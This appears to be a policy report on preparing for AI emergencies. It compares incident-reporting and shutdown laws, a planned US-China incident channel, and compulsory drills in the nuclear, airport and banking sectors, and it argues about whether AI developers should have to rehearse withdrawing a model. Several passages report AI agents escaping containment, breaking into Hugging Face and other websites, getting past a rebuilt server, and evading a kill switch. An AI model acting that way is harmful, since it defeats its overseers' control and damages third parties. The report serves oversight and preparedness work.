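In September 2025, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, concluded that the UK government lacked the powers it would need in an AI crisis. According to Gevao's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, the think tank proposed giving the government powers to compel AI companies to provide information, to direct their actions and, if necessary, to restrict access to a model. It also proposed that companies should have to report serious incidents and should regularly help to test the country's readiness.

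The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 complicates the first claim. In an emergency, ministers can make temporary regulations for "preventing, controlling or mitigating an aspect or effect of the emergency". Emergencies include events that threaten serious damage to human welfare by disrupting health services or supplies of money, water or energy. A wave of AI-assisted attacks on hospitals could meet that definition. Ministers could then, for example, order a British data centre to disconnect a customer.

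But ministers would have to show that the need was urgent and that existing law was not enough. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after thirty days even if it does. No British government used them even during the Covid-19 pandemic. They would also be hard to enforce against a developer whose staff and servers are in California. The think tank is right about most incidents, especially in the early stage, when ministers want to see a developer's logs to learn whether there is an emergency.

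COBR, the committee in which British ministers and officials manage national crises, brings departments together and settles who does what, but it gives them no new legal powers. The AI Security Institute can contribute expertise on the model, but it tests models by agreement with their developers. Exercise organisers could ask someone at COBR to draft the regulations, because without an existing draft, a minister may lose a day waiting for one in a real crisis.

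New legislation did not look close in 2026. The government's AI update of 7 September listed no bill on frontier AI, the most capable models. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute had asked for an AI crisis strategy in February, but they were worried about false information spreading after terrorist attacks and similar events (Horton, 2026, *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*). Such a strategy would help ministers talk to the public during an attack on hospitals, but it would not help them stop the model.

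A foreign government can also cut off Britain's access to a model. The American order on Fable 5 counted every Briton without US residence as a foreign national and cut off British customers without any decision by the British government. A national exercise could therefore begin with a foreign government withdrawing a model that British hospitals depend on.

### State laws that require reports

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of a powerful model, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which he signed a year later, relies on disclosure instead.

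Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a safety framework that covers "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents". They have 15 days to report such an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The office can't order them to stop the model. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

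The law's definition of an incident is narrow. A loss of control counts if it causes "death or bodily injury", and the agents that broke into Hugging Face injured nobody. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside tests designed to elicit it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's lawyers could have argued over each of those conditions. The company disclosed its role two days after the alert, well within the deadline, so the case does not show how a company reluctant to disclose would act.

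SB 53 also protects employees who report catastrophic risks. This partly addresses the problem in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, where worried staff at a developer do not know whom to tell. An employee may be the fastest source of information for a regulator without access to the company's logs.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours. The legislature's original version barred developers from deploying a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", but later amendments removed that ban and brought the act closer to California's. As introduced by Senator Jerry McNerney in 2025, another California bill, SB 813, would have let state-approved private organisations certify AI models and given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. A developer that lost its certificate would have a strong financial reason to withdraw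 the model, but no legal duty to do so.

| Regime | Must developers report incidents, and how fast? | Can an authority order restriction or withdrawal? | Must developers have a response plan? | Must they exercise it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | No duty specific to AI models | Only through emergency regulations, in extreme cases | No | No |
| United States, federal | No general duty for AI developers | No express power; Commerce used export law in June 2026 | No | No |
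| European Union | Yes, "without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code | Yes, under Article 93 | They must reduce serious risks, but the act names no containment plan | No express duty |
| California, SB 53 | Yes, in 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | No | Yes, large developers must describe their incident response | No |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Yes, in 72 hours | No | Yes, as part of a safety framework | No |
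| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Yes, for serious failures, according to Eastern Eye | Yes, through homeland security | They must keep the technical means to respond | Anadolu describes checks after an order, but no drills |

Of these jurisdictions, only the European Union has an express power to order a model's withdrawal, and none of the laws in force requires developers to rehearse a withdrawal. A Californian developer could publish a response procedure that its night staff have never tried and still comply fully with SB 53.

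### A line to Beijing

A model can cause harm in a country whose government has no authority over its developer, so governments also need to warn one another. RAND's American groups wanted a communication line to Beijing that both sides already knew how to use. On 25 September 2026, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a separate dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

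InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the announcement gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would justify a call or what each side would disclose. In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described the channel as something the two countries were setting up. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as also expecting the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

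An incident channel lets a government pass on only what it already knows. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on when to tell each other. The Australian case shows the need for domestic reporting, because even a perfect channel between Washington and Canberra would have helped only if OpenAI had told Washington about the Medicare breach sooner.

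Deciding what should trigger a call is also difficult. Triolo suggests that an agent breaking into websites or other online systems in either country could trigger one. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would give an earlier warning, when a developer might still stop the agents, but it would produce far more calls. If each of OpenAI's notices to more than 100 organisations had meant a call to another government, officials might have stopped treating the calls as urgent.

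Each side also has reason to withhold information. To give a useful warning, the caller would have to describe what the agents can do and how to recognise them, which might reveal a weakness or an advance the caller wants to hide. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. The two governments could practise with an invented incident so that duty officers can find out whether the call gets through, whether the person answering understands it, and how much their own superiors will let them say.

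## What industries with compulsory drills have learned

Nuclear plants, airports, banks and British government departments must practise for emergencies, while AI developers can choose whether to rehearse withdrawing a deployed model. The US programme for nuclear plants is in its fifth decade, according to FEMA's *Radiological Emergency Preparedness Program Manual* (2023). The rules differ most in who judges the exercise and what happens after a poor result.

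| | US nuclear plants | US airports | EU financial firms (attack test) | UK government bodies (cyber) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Federal regulations, tied to the reactor's licence | Federal regulations, tied to the airport's certificate | EU regulation | Binding government policy |
| How often | Every 2 years | Every 3 years | Every 3 years, for selected firms | Every year |
| Who writes the scenario | The operator, with state and local planners | The airport | Specialists in cyber threats, with the supervisor's approval | The organisation |
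| Notice | Players know the date but not the scenario | Players usually know the date | Defenders do not know | The organisation decides |
| Who assesses | Two federal agencies | The airport, subject to federal inspection | The testers and the supervisor | The organisation |
| After a failure | Proof of repair; in the end, the licence is at risk | The airport corrects its plan | A repair plan for the supervisor | The organisation manages the risk |
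| Publication | Federal evaluation reports | No duty to publish | Results stay confidential | No duty to publish |

### A reactor licence at stake

The United States tightened its rules after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. In an emergency, a plant's operator deals with the reactor, while state and local authorities warn, shelter or evacuate nearby residents. They all take part in the same exercise. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, assesses the operator, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) assesses the authorities.

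A joint exercise can reveal faults in how organisations work together. A control room might recognise a serious accident within minutes but send the correct warning to a county office that had closed at five. Both could do well in separate exercises, because the organisers would deliver the warning to the county themselves.

FEMA (1998) relied mainly on the results of these exercises to confirm that a site was prepared. FEMA's *2021 Annual Report* also lists separate drills, reviews of the plans and annual letters of certification. These extra checks are useful because an exercise held every two years tests a site's performance on only one day.

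If an exercise exposes a weakness, FEMA expects the state to show that it has fixed the problem, either by amending its plan or through other measures such as a remedial exercise. A FEMA official then certifies the correction. Under an arrangement between the two agencies, FEMA gives the NRC findings to use in licensing, and these findings can draw on the results of joint exercises. If the NRC concludes that the public would not be adequately protected, and nobody fixes the problem within four months, the NRC has to decide whether to shut the reactor down. The possibility of a shutdown gives the operator a strong reason to care whether local emergency measures, such as the county's sirens, work.

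Exercises can become predictable. If every scenario ends in a large release of radiation, players learn to prepare for one before they have any evidence of it. Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules therefore require varied scenarios over an eight-year cycle, including an attack on the plant, an emergency that escalates fast, and one with little or no release.

Assessors also needed time to work out what to look for. In 2001, more than twenty years after the Three Mile Island accident, FEMA's notice *Radiological Emergency Preparedness* replaced 34 evaluation criteria with six broad areas. No US plant has had a comparable accident since Three Mile Island, so even this long record of drills can't show how well the participants would manage a real evacuation.

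### Airports and ministries that assess themselves

US airports that serve scheduled flights by large airliners must hold a full-scale exercise at least every 36 months, according to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. They must also review their emergency plan with every organisation involved at least every 12 months. The review costs less than an exercise and can catch a wrong phone number before it disrupts one. The regulations also require airports to give the Federal Aviation Administration certain records on request, such as those of rescue crews' training. An inspector can use these records to check that training took place, but would have to watch an exercise to judge how well people performed.

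The Government of Canada's *Canadian Aviation Regulations* (2022) require airports to hold full-scale exercises simulating a major aircraft accident, at least every two years at designated international airports and every four years at others. An airport therefore can't meet the requirement by practising for something easier. A similar rule for AI could require exercises in withdrawing a model.

Running exercises takes a small share of a large organisation's staff. Denver International Airport had about 1,375 employees when the US National Academies studied it, and two of them worked full time on exercises, alongside a manager. Together, the three made up roughly 0.2 per cent of the staff. Exercises also take up the time of police, firefighters and paramedics, who are not included in that figure.

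The UK's *Government Cyber Security Policy* requires government departments and the public bodies they oversee to exercise their cyber response plans at least once a year. Over one or more exercises, they must test every part of the response and involve everyone with a role in it, including senior decision-makers. They must also record the lessons, share them with senior leaders and act on them.

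Each organisation chooses the format, which can be a workshop, a tabletop or a live exercise. A department could comply for years without practising on its real computer systems. One that does not comply must manage the risk formally and should plan to comply later. This flexibility suits small public bodies with few staff, but an organisation that does badly faces no penalty as severe as losing a reactor licence.

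### Unannounced attacks on banks

Financial regulators go further by requiring tests on live systems. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. Under Article 26, firms chosen by their supervisors must let professional testers attack them with the methods of real criminal or state hackers at least once every three years. The attack lasts at least twelve weeks and targets the live systems behind critical services. A few people inside the firm manage the test, but the staff who defend its systems do not know about it.

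Because of this secrecy, the test can measure how long the defenders take to notice an intruder. The firm then gives its supervisor a plan for fixing the faults the testers found. The supervisor certifies that the test followed the rules but doesn't award a grade, so firms have less reason to hide faults, though their customers can't find out which bank did badly.

DORA also requires something like a rollback drill. Under Article 11, all but the smallest firms must test their response and recovery plans every year and after substantial changes to critical systems. The tests include switching from the main systems to the backups.

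Many banks rely on the same few cloud companies, so one bank's test of its supplier might disrupt the supplier's other customers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) lets several financial firms test a shared supplier together. AI developers that rent machines from the same host have the same problem and could also run joint tests.

About every two years, banks, payment companies and public authorities take part in SIMEX, the Bank of England's simulation of a disruption that affects the whole sector and that no single firm can handle. The industry and the authorities cooperate on the exercise without a specific legal duty to do so. Participants know the date in advance, nobody passes or fails, and the Bank publishes general lessons without ranking firms. The exercise can reveal, for example, that two banks would contradict each other in public.

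### Thin evidence from real emergencies

Most research on exercises comes from health care, and little of it measures how participants perform in a real emergency. For *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness*, Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues (2026) screened more than 2,400 studies and found 13 that met their criteria. Many of the 13 measured several outcomes.

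| Outcome | Example | Studies, out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction | Participants find the exercise useful | 10 |
| Learning | Participants score higher on a knowledge test | 10 |
| Performance during the exercise | Participants sort simulated casualties correctly | 8 |
| Later behaviour | Participants use what they practised at work | 2 |
| Results | An organisation improves its plans or its response | 3 |

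Of the 13 studies, only one was a randomised trial, with 83 paramedic students, and only one followed participants into a real mass-casualty emergency, the Manchester Arena bombing of 2017.

Other reviews found similar gaps. Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, included 15 studies, ten of which evaluated a single exercise. Only six gave enough information to meet more than half of the reviewers' quality criteria, and in several, the people who designed the exercise also drew the lessons from it. Mahdi and colleagues reviewed 29 papers in *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)* (2023). They call exercises an excellent tool for improving disaster planning but recommend more rigorous evaluation. *Learning interventions and training methods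 in health emergencies*, a broader review of 101 studies of what trainees learned, concludes that training improves knowledge and confidence. It covers many kinds of training, so it can't isolate the effect of exercises.

There is even less research on exercises in cybersecurity, the field closest to AI. *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* (Vykopal, Čeleda et al., 2024) examined 140 papers and found 14 worth reviewing in detail. Three dealt with assessing participants or facilitators, and only one proposed a structured way to score trainees.

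Repeating a drill seems to improve performance in later drills. In *Full-scale simulations to improve disaster preparedness in hospital pharmacies*, four Swiss hospital pharmacies each held two exercises at least four months apart. Staff completed 69 per cent of the expected actions in the first and 84 per cent in the second, and the time to assemble a crisis team fell from 23 minutes to 5. After the first exercise, three of the pharmacies wrote disaster plans and the fourth improved the one it had. The plans may matter more than the faster times, since they remain when staff leave. But every pharmacy did both exercises, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from practice and how much from other changes over those months.

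None of these reviews compares organisations that are legally required to hold exercises with similar ones that hold them voluntarily. The research therefore provides much less evidence about whether a legal requirement helps than about whether exercises help.

### Two lessons from one night in Manchester

On 22 May 2017, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena. Two months earlier, local hospitals and ambulance crews had practised for an attack of this kind. Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020) studied how this practice affected the response in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises in the response to a mass casualty terrorist incident*.

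The region was developing a plan that told each hospital in advance how many casualties to expect. In Exercise Elsa, 108 people, mostly commanders, worked through the plan in a one-day tabletop exercise. A week later, in Exercise Socrates, staff used it in real time to distribute 187 casualties from a simulated bombing and gun attack at Manchester airport. The hospitals found they could cope with their allotted numbers.

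The plan was still unfinished when the real bomb went off, but the responders used it. One told the researchers that they would not have dared to without the Socrates exercise. Ambulance controllers didn't have to phone hospitals to ask how many patients each could take. Another responder had learned in the exercise to keep operating theatres free for head injuries, did so that night, and believed it saved lives. Staff had also fixed simple problems with the blood supply before the bombing.

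The study's survey is less impressive than these accounts. Of 86 health workers who answered, 36 had taken part in an exercise. They felt better prepared by their training than the others did, but rated their own performance about the same. The difference in how prepared they felt was the only clear one among 18 comparisons, although its *p*-value of 0.001 would survive a correction for testing so many (0.05 divided by 18 is about 0.003). Skryabina and colleagues call their evidence "objective", which is too strong for volunteers' answers about themselves. However, comparing individuals may understate the benefit, because even people who had never attended an exercise worked under the plan that the exercises had tested.

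Participants valued the live exercise more. Of those who attended Socrates, the live exercise, 24 out of 28 said it made a difference to their response, against 5 out of 13 for Elsa, the tabletop. The comparison is unfair because eight people attended both, and most of those surveyed had hands-on jobs, while the tabletop was mainly for commanders. Elsa may also have helped indirectly, by giving commanders a first look at the plan before others tried it.

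In May 2016, the police also took part in Exercise Winchester Accord, which simulated an attack on a Manchester shopping centre. During the exercise, the force duty officer, the inspector who runs the first stage of the police response, had more to do than one person could manage, and firefighters arrived an hour and a half late. Fire officers later raised the communication failure with the police, according to The Independent's *Manchester Arena inquiry*. The Independent also reported that another exercise, in July, simulated an attack in the room where the bomber would strike ten months later.

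A year after Winchester Accord, the same problem arose in the response to the Manchester Arena bombing. Other services struggled to reach the police duty officer by phone, and firefighters took about two hours to reach the arena. The chair of the public inquiry, Sir John Saunders, found that the officer "simply had too much to do" and called the exercise a "significant missed opportunity", according to The Independent. The officer denied that he had been overwhelmed. Greater Manchester Police accepted that it had not acted on lessons from earlier exercises that could have reduced his burden.

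Some fixes came quickly. Greater Manchester Fire and Rescue Service's *GMFRS improvements since 2017* lists a dedicated phone line to the duty officer, set up the month after the bombing, and a shared radio channel, which control rooms now test three times a day. In November, the emergency services held an unannounced exercise to test their initial response.

The hospitals had some advantages over the police. Their exercise was more recent, and staff could fix problems such as the blood supply within their own departments. The fire officers who noticed the communication failure had no authority over the police, so they could only write to them. An AI exercise could easily end the same way. If an engineer at a cloud host discovers that nobody at the developer answers the emergency line, she can report it, but only the developer can staff the line.

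### A pandemic exercise and a secret report

Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of a severe flu pandemic that the British government ran in 2016, had a similar outcome. The final report found the country's preparedness "not currently sufficient" for the extreme demands of such a pandemic. But the UK Covid-19 Inquiry heard that the government kept the lessons secret from local authorities, as Peters reported in *Lloyd: Pandemic simulation kept secret from sector*. Those authorities are responsible for much of the country's social care, and without the lessons they would have struggled to fix the weaknesses the exercise had found.

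Officials set up a programme to carry out Cygnus's recommendations, but Emma Reed, a senior health official, told the inquiry that important parts had not been prioritised. Fixing every fault might still have left large gaps, because the exercise was about flu. Officials expected an emerging infectious disease to stay within health settings and cause few casualties. Reed knew of no discussions about planning for self-isolation, border closures or mass quarantine, according to NHS Providers, which represents NHS hospitals and other services.

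Hallett's *Module 1* (2024), the inquiry's first report, recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, according to the environmental health institute REHIS. The report also recommended that the government publish the findings and lessons of its emergency exercises. Publishing them would make it harder to withhold a report from the people who need it, and would let outsiders ask a year later what had changed. In its June 2025 progress update, the UK Government (2025) marked a related recommendation on preparedness reports as closed, but not those on holding regular exercises and publishing their lessons.

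### What carries over to AI models

Assessing several organisations together would suit AI, because a developer, its cloud hosts and its main customers also depend on one another's warnings. A reactor's neighbours are easy to identify and invite, but OpenAI could not have known in advance to invite an Australian health portal. A joint AI exercise therefore needs someone to play an organisation that has never dealt with the developer and whose receptionist may well mistake the warning for a scam.

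The number of copies is a bigger obstacle. The NRC knows where every commercial reactor is and who runs it, but a model may run on several companies' clouds, and a thief may have another copy. An exercise can test whether the developer reaches the copies on its list, but not whether the list is complete. With an open-weight model, there may be no operator to assess. In that case, only FEMA's half of the nuclear regime would have a close equivalent, which would assess the public authorities and hosting companies that would have to respond.

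Fixed intervals suit reactors, which change slowly. If an AI developer replaced its main model every four months, it would go through six models in the two years between nuclear-style exercises and nine in the three years between airport-style ones. DORA's requirement to test again after substantial changes fits AI better, as does the British cyber policy's advice to exercise more often when systems or threats change. A developer could hold an exercise when it introduces a new model, a new cloud partner or a new tool for its agents.

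A full-scale exercise after every such change would exhaust everyone involved. English hospitals hold a communication exercise every six months, a tabletop exercise every year and a live exercise every three years, according to Skryabina and colleagues. A developer could similarly phone its emergency contacts every month, restore the fallback version on a replica whenever it releases a model, and include hosts and customers in an exercise once a year.

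FEMA's demand for proof of repair could apply to AI containment almost unchanged. When OpenAI rebuilt the server its agents had taken over in July 2026, it could have held a remedial exercise in which testers tried to get out before the agents returned. This might have found the remaining routes to the internet. OpenAI did something similar after the September escape.

Unlike radiation in a nuclear evacuation drill, an AI agent may look for gaps in the plan meant to contain it. The bank tests are a better guide for that case because the testers change their methods when the defenders block them. However, the testers are people who will stop when the firm asks, and an AI agent may not. AI exercises also need varied scenarios, including some false alarms in which the right decision is to leave the model running.

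When a developer withdraws a popular model, its customers may all turn to the same one or two alternatives, which might not have enough computing power for everyone. Providers could adapt Manchester's casualty plan by agreeing in advance how many hospitals and emergency services each would take on, then run a drill to check that they can cope with those numbers.

AI companies may also be able to learn faster than hospitals whether drills help. Hospitals rarely face the large terrorist attacks they drill for, but a big developer's on-call staff deal with real alerts all the time. A developer with several on-call teams could randomly choose which ones drill first, then compare how quickly they all handle real alerts over the next few months. If the drilled teams were no faster, the developer would know to change the drill.

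## Should regulators require drills of AI developers

A regulator could require a developer to have the technical means to stop a deployed model, to write a plan for using them, or to hold drills. The laws in force in California and the EU require developers to write plans or reduce risks. The AI Kill Switch Act, the most detailed bill in Congress, would require the technical means, but neither the bill nor those laws require drills.

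### An off switch and a test of it

When House members introduced the Kill Switch Act, Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation said that advanced models "should never be deployed without a reliable off switch", according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). The AI Policy Network and the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaign for safeguards, also back the bill, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*. A developer without the required switch could pay up to $2 million a day, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

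Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, a developer would have to "maintain a technical capability" to stop a model, but would have no express duty to test it. Officials would check a shutdown only after ordering one, when it would be late to discover that the switch was unreliable. A shutdown command can work on a company's own servers during an inspection but miss the cloud partner's copy of the model. Tom's Hardware mentions a startup that had to pause its testing after a kill switch failed to stop an agent.

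Requiring only a drill would also leave a gap, because a developer could report every year that a rollback takes two days, change nothing, and still comply. A regulator therefore needs both a standard, such as withdrawing a model from every access route within four hours, and a drill that checks whether the developer meets it. The secretary of homeland security, who would write the detailed rules under the bill, might argue that the requirement to "maintain" a switch includes testing it. A developer could dispute that reading, so Congress would do better to add a sentence requiring tests.

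### Who has proposed exercises

Many researchers recommend exercises, but few call for a law requiring developers to hold them. Somani and colleagues advise developers to agree on a procedure for escalating emergencies and to test it in regular training exercises. They ask governments to consider compulsory incident reporting, but leave the exercises to the companies.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, comes closer to proposing a legal duty. According to Whittaker's summary for the law firm Burges Salmon, the centre wants the government to test the country's readiness regularly, with leading AI companies taking part, as part of a framework for a future AI bill. These exercises would test society's response as a whole, so a developer could take part in every one without ever trying its own rollback procedure.

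*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2025) recommends that AI developers, computing providers and government agencies hold regular tabletop exercises based on past incidents and near misses. Participants would find it hard to dismiss such scenarios as far-fetched, but the exercises may prepare them better for a repeat of those events than for a new kind of emergency.

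Some proposals from 2026 would use exercises to find out which rules work. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* proposes comparing teams that use its early-warning system with teams that respond as they do now. In one of its scenarios, an insider tries to steal data through a developer's internal agent. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report by Chinese and international experts, recommends controlled pilots of incident reporting and response to inform later rules. A pilot would suit containment drills because research on exercises hasn't settled whether requiring them helps.

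### Untested plans and staged drills

Supporters of required drills argue that untested plans tend to fail. OpenAI's experience in July 2026 supports this claim, since agents got past the rebuilt server within a day of the tests resuming.

Companies also say that drills are useful, so the dispute is mainly about whether regulators should require them. NVIDIA's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, describes drills as a way to stress-test response plans and shorten hazardous incidents. After the 2024 exercise in Reston, Microsoft's chief cybersecurity adviser, Bret Arsenault, said in CISA's announcement that practising scenarios drives learning.

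Requiring drills could make them worse. A company that only wants to comply will choose a scenario it expects to pass rather than a difficult one it could learn from, warn the staff and put its best engineer on duty. Preparing for even this drill would have some value, because someone would have to update the phone list and load the old model. But a regulator who read the result would think the company was better prepared than it is on an ordinary night.

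The regulator could make drills harder to rig by having someone outside the company choose the time and the simulated fault. It could also refrain from punishing honest failures, so that the company has less to gain from an easy drill. These steps would make it harder for managers to hide weaknesses for years, though they would not make managers curious about those weaknesses.

### Competition, cost and China

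Even a company that believes in drills has reasons to put them off. Drills take up the time of engineers who could be building the next model, customers can't see which companies have run them, and a failed drill leaves an embarrassing record that a competitor that skipped the exercise doesn't have.

The record of voluntary promises suggests that this pressure matters. Zhang and colleagues report that eight of the twenty companies that promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks had not done so. They also note that Anthropic cited collective action problems when it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, since a company that holds back alone may lose ground to others. A rule requiring all the main developers to run drills would remove much of the worry that running them means falling behind.

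There is a reasonable case for keeping drills voluntary. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), whose co-authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, lists tabletop exercises among the measures that could build trust, chiefly between states. It argues that voluntary measures attract parties who would refuse a treaty, are easy to change as the technology changes, and can start small and grow into formal rules. It also acknowledges that they are easy to discard. Three years later, companies take part in exercises, but nobody has turned these into a formal duty to practise containment.

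The US administration opposes stricter rules. President Trump argues that tighter limits on AI could help Beijing strengthen its position, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the government also wants a federal framework that overrides differing state laws and makes compliance cheaper. Senator Ted Cruz has also called for federal rules, to prevent a chaotic patchwork of rules, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The industry is divided. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation "too blunt" and wanted Congress to make developers disclose how they test their models.

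*AI Executives Believe a Serious 'Incident' Is 'Inevitable'* (2026), a conservative opinion piece from PJ Media, argues that halting AI development could damage a fragile economy because more than a trillion dollars has gone into AI infrastructure. It also warns that public hysteria after an incident could set American AI back by a decade.

The arguments about China and the economy are much stronger against stopping AI development than against drills. A yearly rollback on a replica takes no product off the market and uses little computing power. Drills might also reduce the danger of hysteria, because after an incident a company that had practised a narrow restriction could offer Congress a measure short of a general shutdown.

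The patchwork argument applies more directly. Ten states could demand ten joint exercises, each with its own scenario and forms. A single federal exercise that the states agreed to accept would avoid this duplication. The Frontier Act, another House bill, might not prevent it. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, describes it as overriding state law for only three functions and leaving states free to regulate deployment, so a state might still require its own drill of a deployed model.

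Mandatory drills would burden small firms most. If a joint tabletop exercise took ten employees one day and two organisers four weeks, it would use 50 working days in all. At 220 working days per employee a year, that is about 0.005 per cent of annual staff time for a developer with 5,000 employees, but more than 1 per cent for a firm with 20. This is a good reason to exempt small firms or lend them a ready-made exercise, but not to exempt the largest developers.

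CSIS found that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. A drill requirement based on what NVIDIA and OpenAI already say they do would therefore have a better chance of being adopted than one that copied the nuclear regime.

### Harm to people outside the company

If a developer is slow to stop a dangerous model, other people suffer much of the harm. An attacker recently stole data on tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers, allegedly with AI tools from Chinese developers including DeepSeek, according to an Axios article reposted by Ya Libnan. A large customer of a developer can require drills in its contract, but people whose bank is attacked by someone else using the model have no contract with the developer. Harm to third parties is a standard reason for regulation, and probably the best reason to require drills.

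The Korean case also supports the opponents' argument, because DeepSeek's models are open-weight. The attacker also used Anthropic's Claude Code, but allegedly to ask where to sell the data. Withdrawing Claude might have hindered the sale without preventing the theft. PJ Media argues that shutting down the leading companies would do no good, because open-weight models are easy to get and almost as powerful.

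The availability of other models matters more in some emergencies than in others. In the FlowGPT scenario, criminals could switch to a free model. But if the commercial model is six months ahead at finding software flaws, withdrawing it could give defenders some of that time. When a developer's own agents are attacking someone, other models make no difference. For example, only OpenAI could stop its agents at the source. Researchers at the firm Asymmetric Security traced the agents' activity to at least 55 more websites between March and September, including those of the Mayo Clinic and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, El Balad reports.

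A rollback drill would be nearly pointless for an open-weight developer. Regulators could instead require the developer to practise something it can do, such as warning the main hosting companies and telling them how to recognise the model.

Business customers worry that a model they rely on will suddenly stop working. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises this concern about government-ordered shutdowns, and it would also apply to a drill on the live service. Running the drill on a replica avoids nearly all of the disruption. Customers' dependence is also a reason to practise, because a hospital that has never tried its fallback would find a real withdrawal much harder than a planned test at a quiet time.

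### Knowing whom to call

Governments also need to know how to reach developers, hosts and one another. The World Internet Conference report assessed 24 countries' public documents up to the end of August 2026. About 40 per cent of the countries had fairly stable arrangements for responding to incidents. Only seven had such arrangements for cross-border notification, case sharing and joint exercises, and only six had them for reporting incidents and near misses. Because the report relied on public documents, it could have missed confidential arrangements or counted some that have never worked in practice.

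Opponents of a drill requirement can reply that incident reporting would solve this more cheaply. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that existing reporting was not enough in July and that the attack on Hugging Face shows the need for better rules on sharing information. Nathaniel Moran, one of the Kill Switch Act's sponsors, had already introduced a bill in June that would require developers to report safety incidents. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have also voluntarily agreed to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, but the Future of Life Institute (2025) found it unclear how they use the agreement.

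Better reporting would help, and might well be worth more than a yearly drill, but it wouldn't give officials practice in acting on reports. A developer also can't report what it hasn't noticed, and it may not know which incidents count. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, nobody has settled which ones are "critical" enough to report. To help clarify this for AI, the organisers of an exercise could give twenty invented cases to a developer and an agency separately, ask each which ones call for a report, and compare the answers.

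Reporting and drills can also support each other. Under *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025), a developer would write a "national security case" before releasing a model, and any event that weakened a claim in it would count as an incident. The developer would report the incident to an agency within 24 hours, and the agency would help contain it. If the case claimed that engineers could roll the model back within an hour, a drill in which the rollback took three hours would arguably count as an incident.

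### The choices a rule must make

| Choice | Lighter rule | Stricter rule | Main risk of the stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which developers | The few largest | All above a computing threshold | Burden on small firms |
| Type of exercise | Tabletop | Operational drill | Cost, and disruption if it uses the live service |
| Notice | Date agreed beforehand | Any day within a set period | Staff may mistake a real alert for a drill |
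| Scenario | Developer writes it | Authority or outside tester writes it | Author may not know the systems |
| Participants | Developer alone | Hosts, customers and authorities too | Difficult to arrange, and participants may guard secrets |
| Timing | Once a year | Also after relevant changes | Fatigue |
| Response to failure | Duty to repair | Pass mark and penalties | Easy drills |
| Publication | Combined figures | Each developer's results | Help to attackers |

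The Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act offer two ways to decide which developers a drill rule would cover. The Kill Switch Act uses thresholds for a company's revenue and its model's computing cost, and officials who revise them would have to consider the burden on small businesses. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a "large" developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. A drill rule could require a tabletop exercise for large developers and an operational drill for very large ones.

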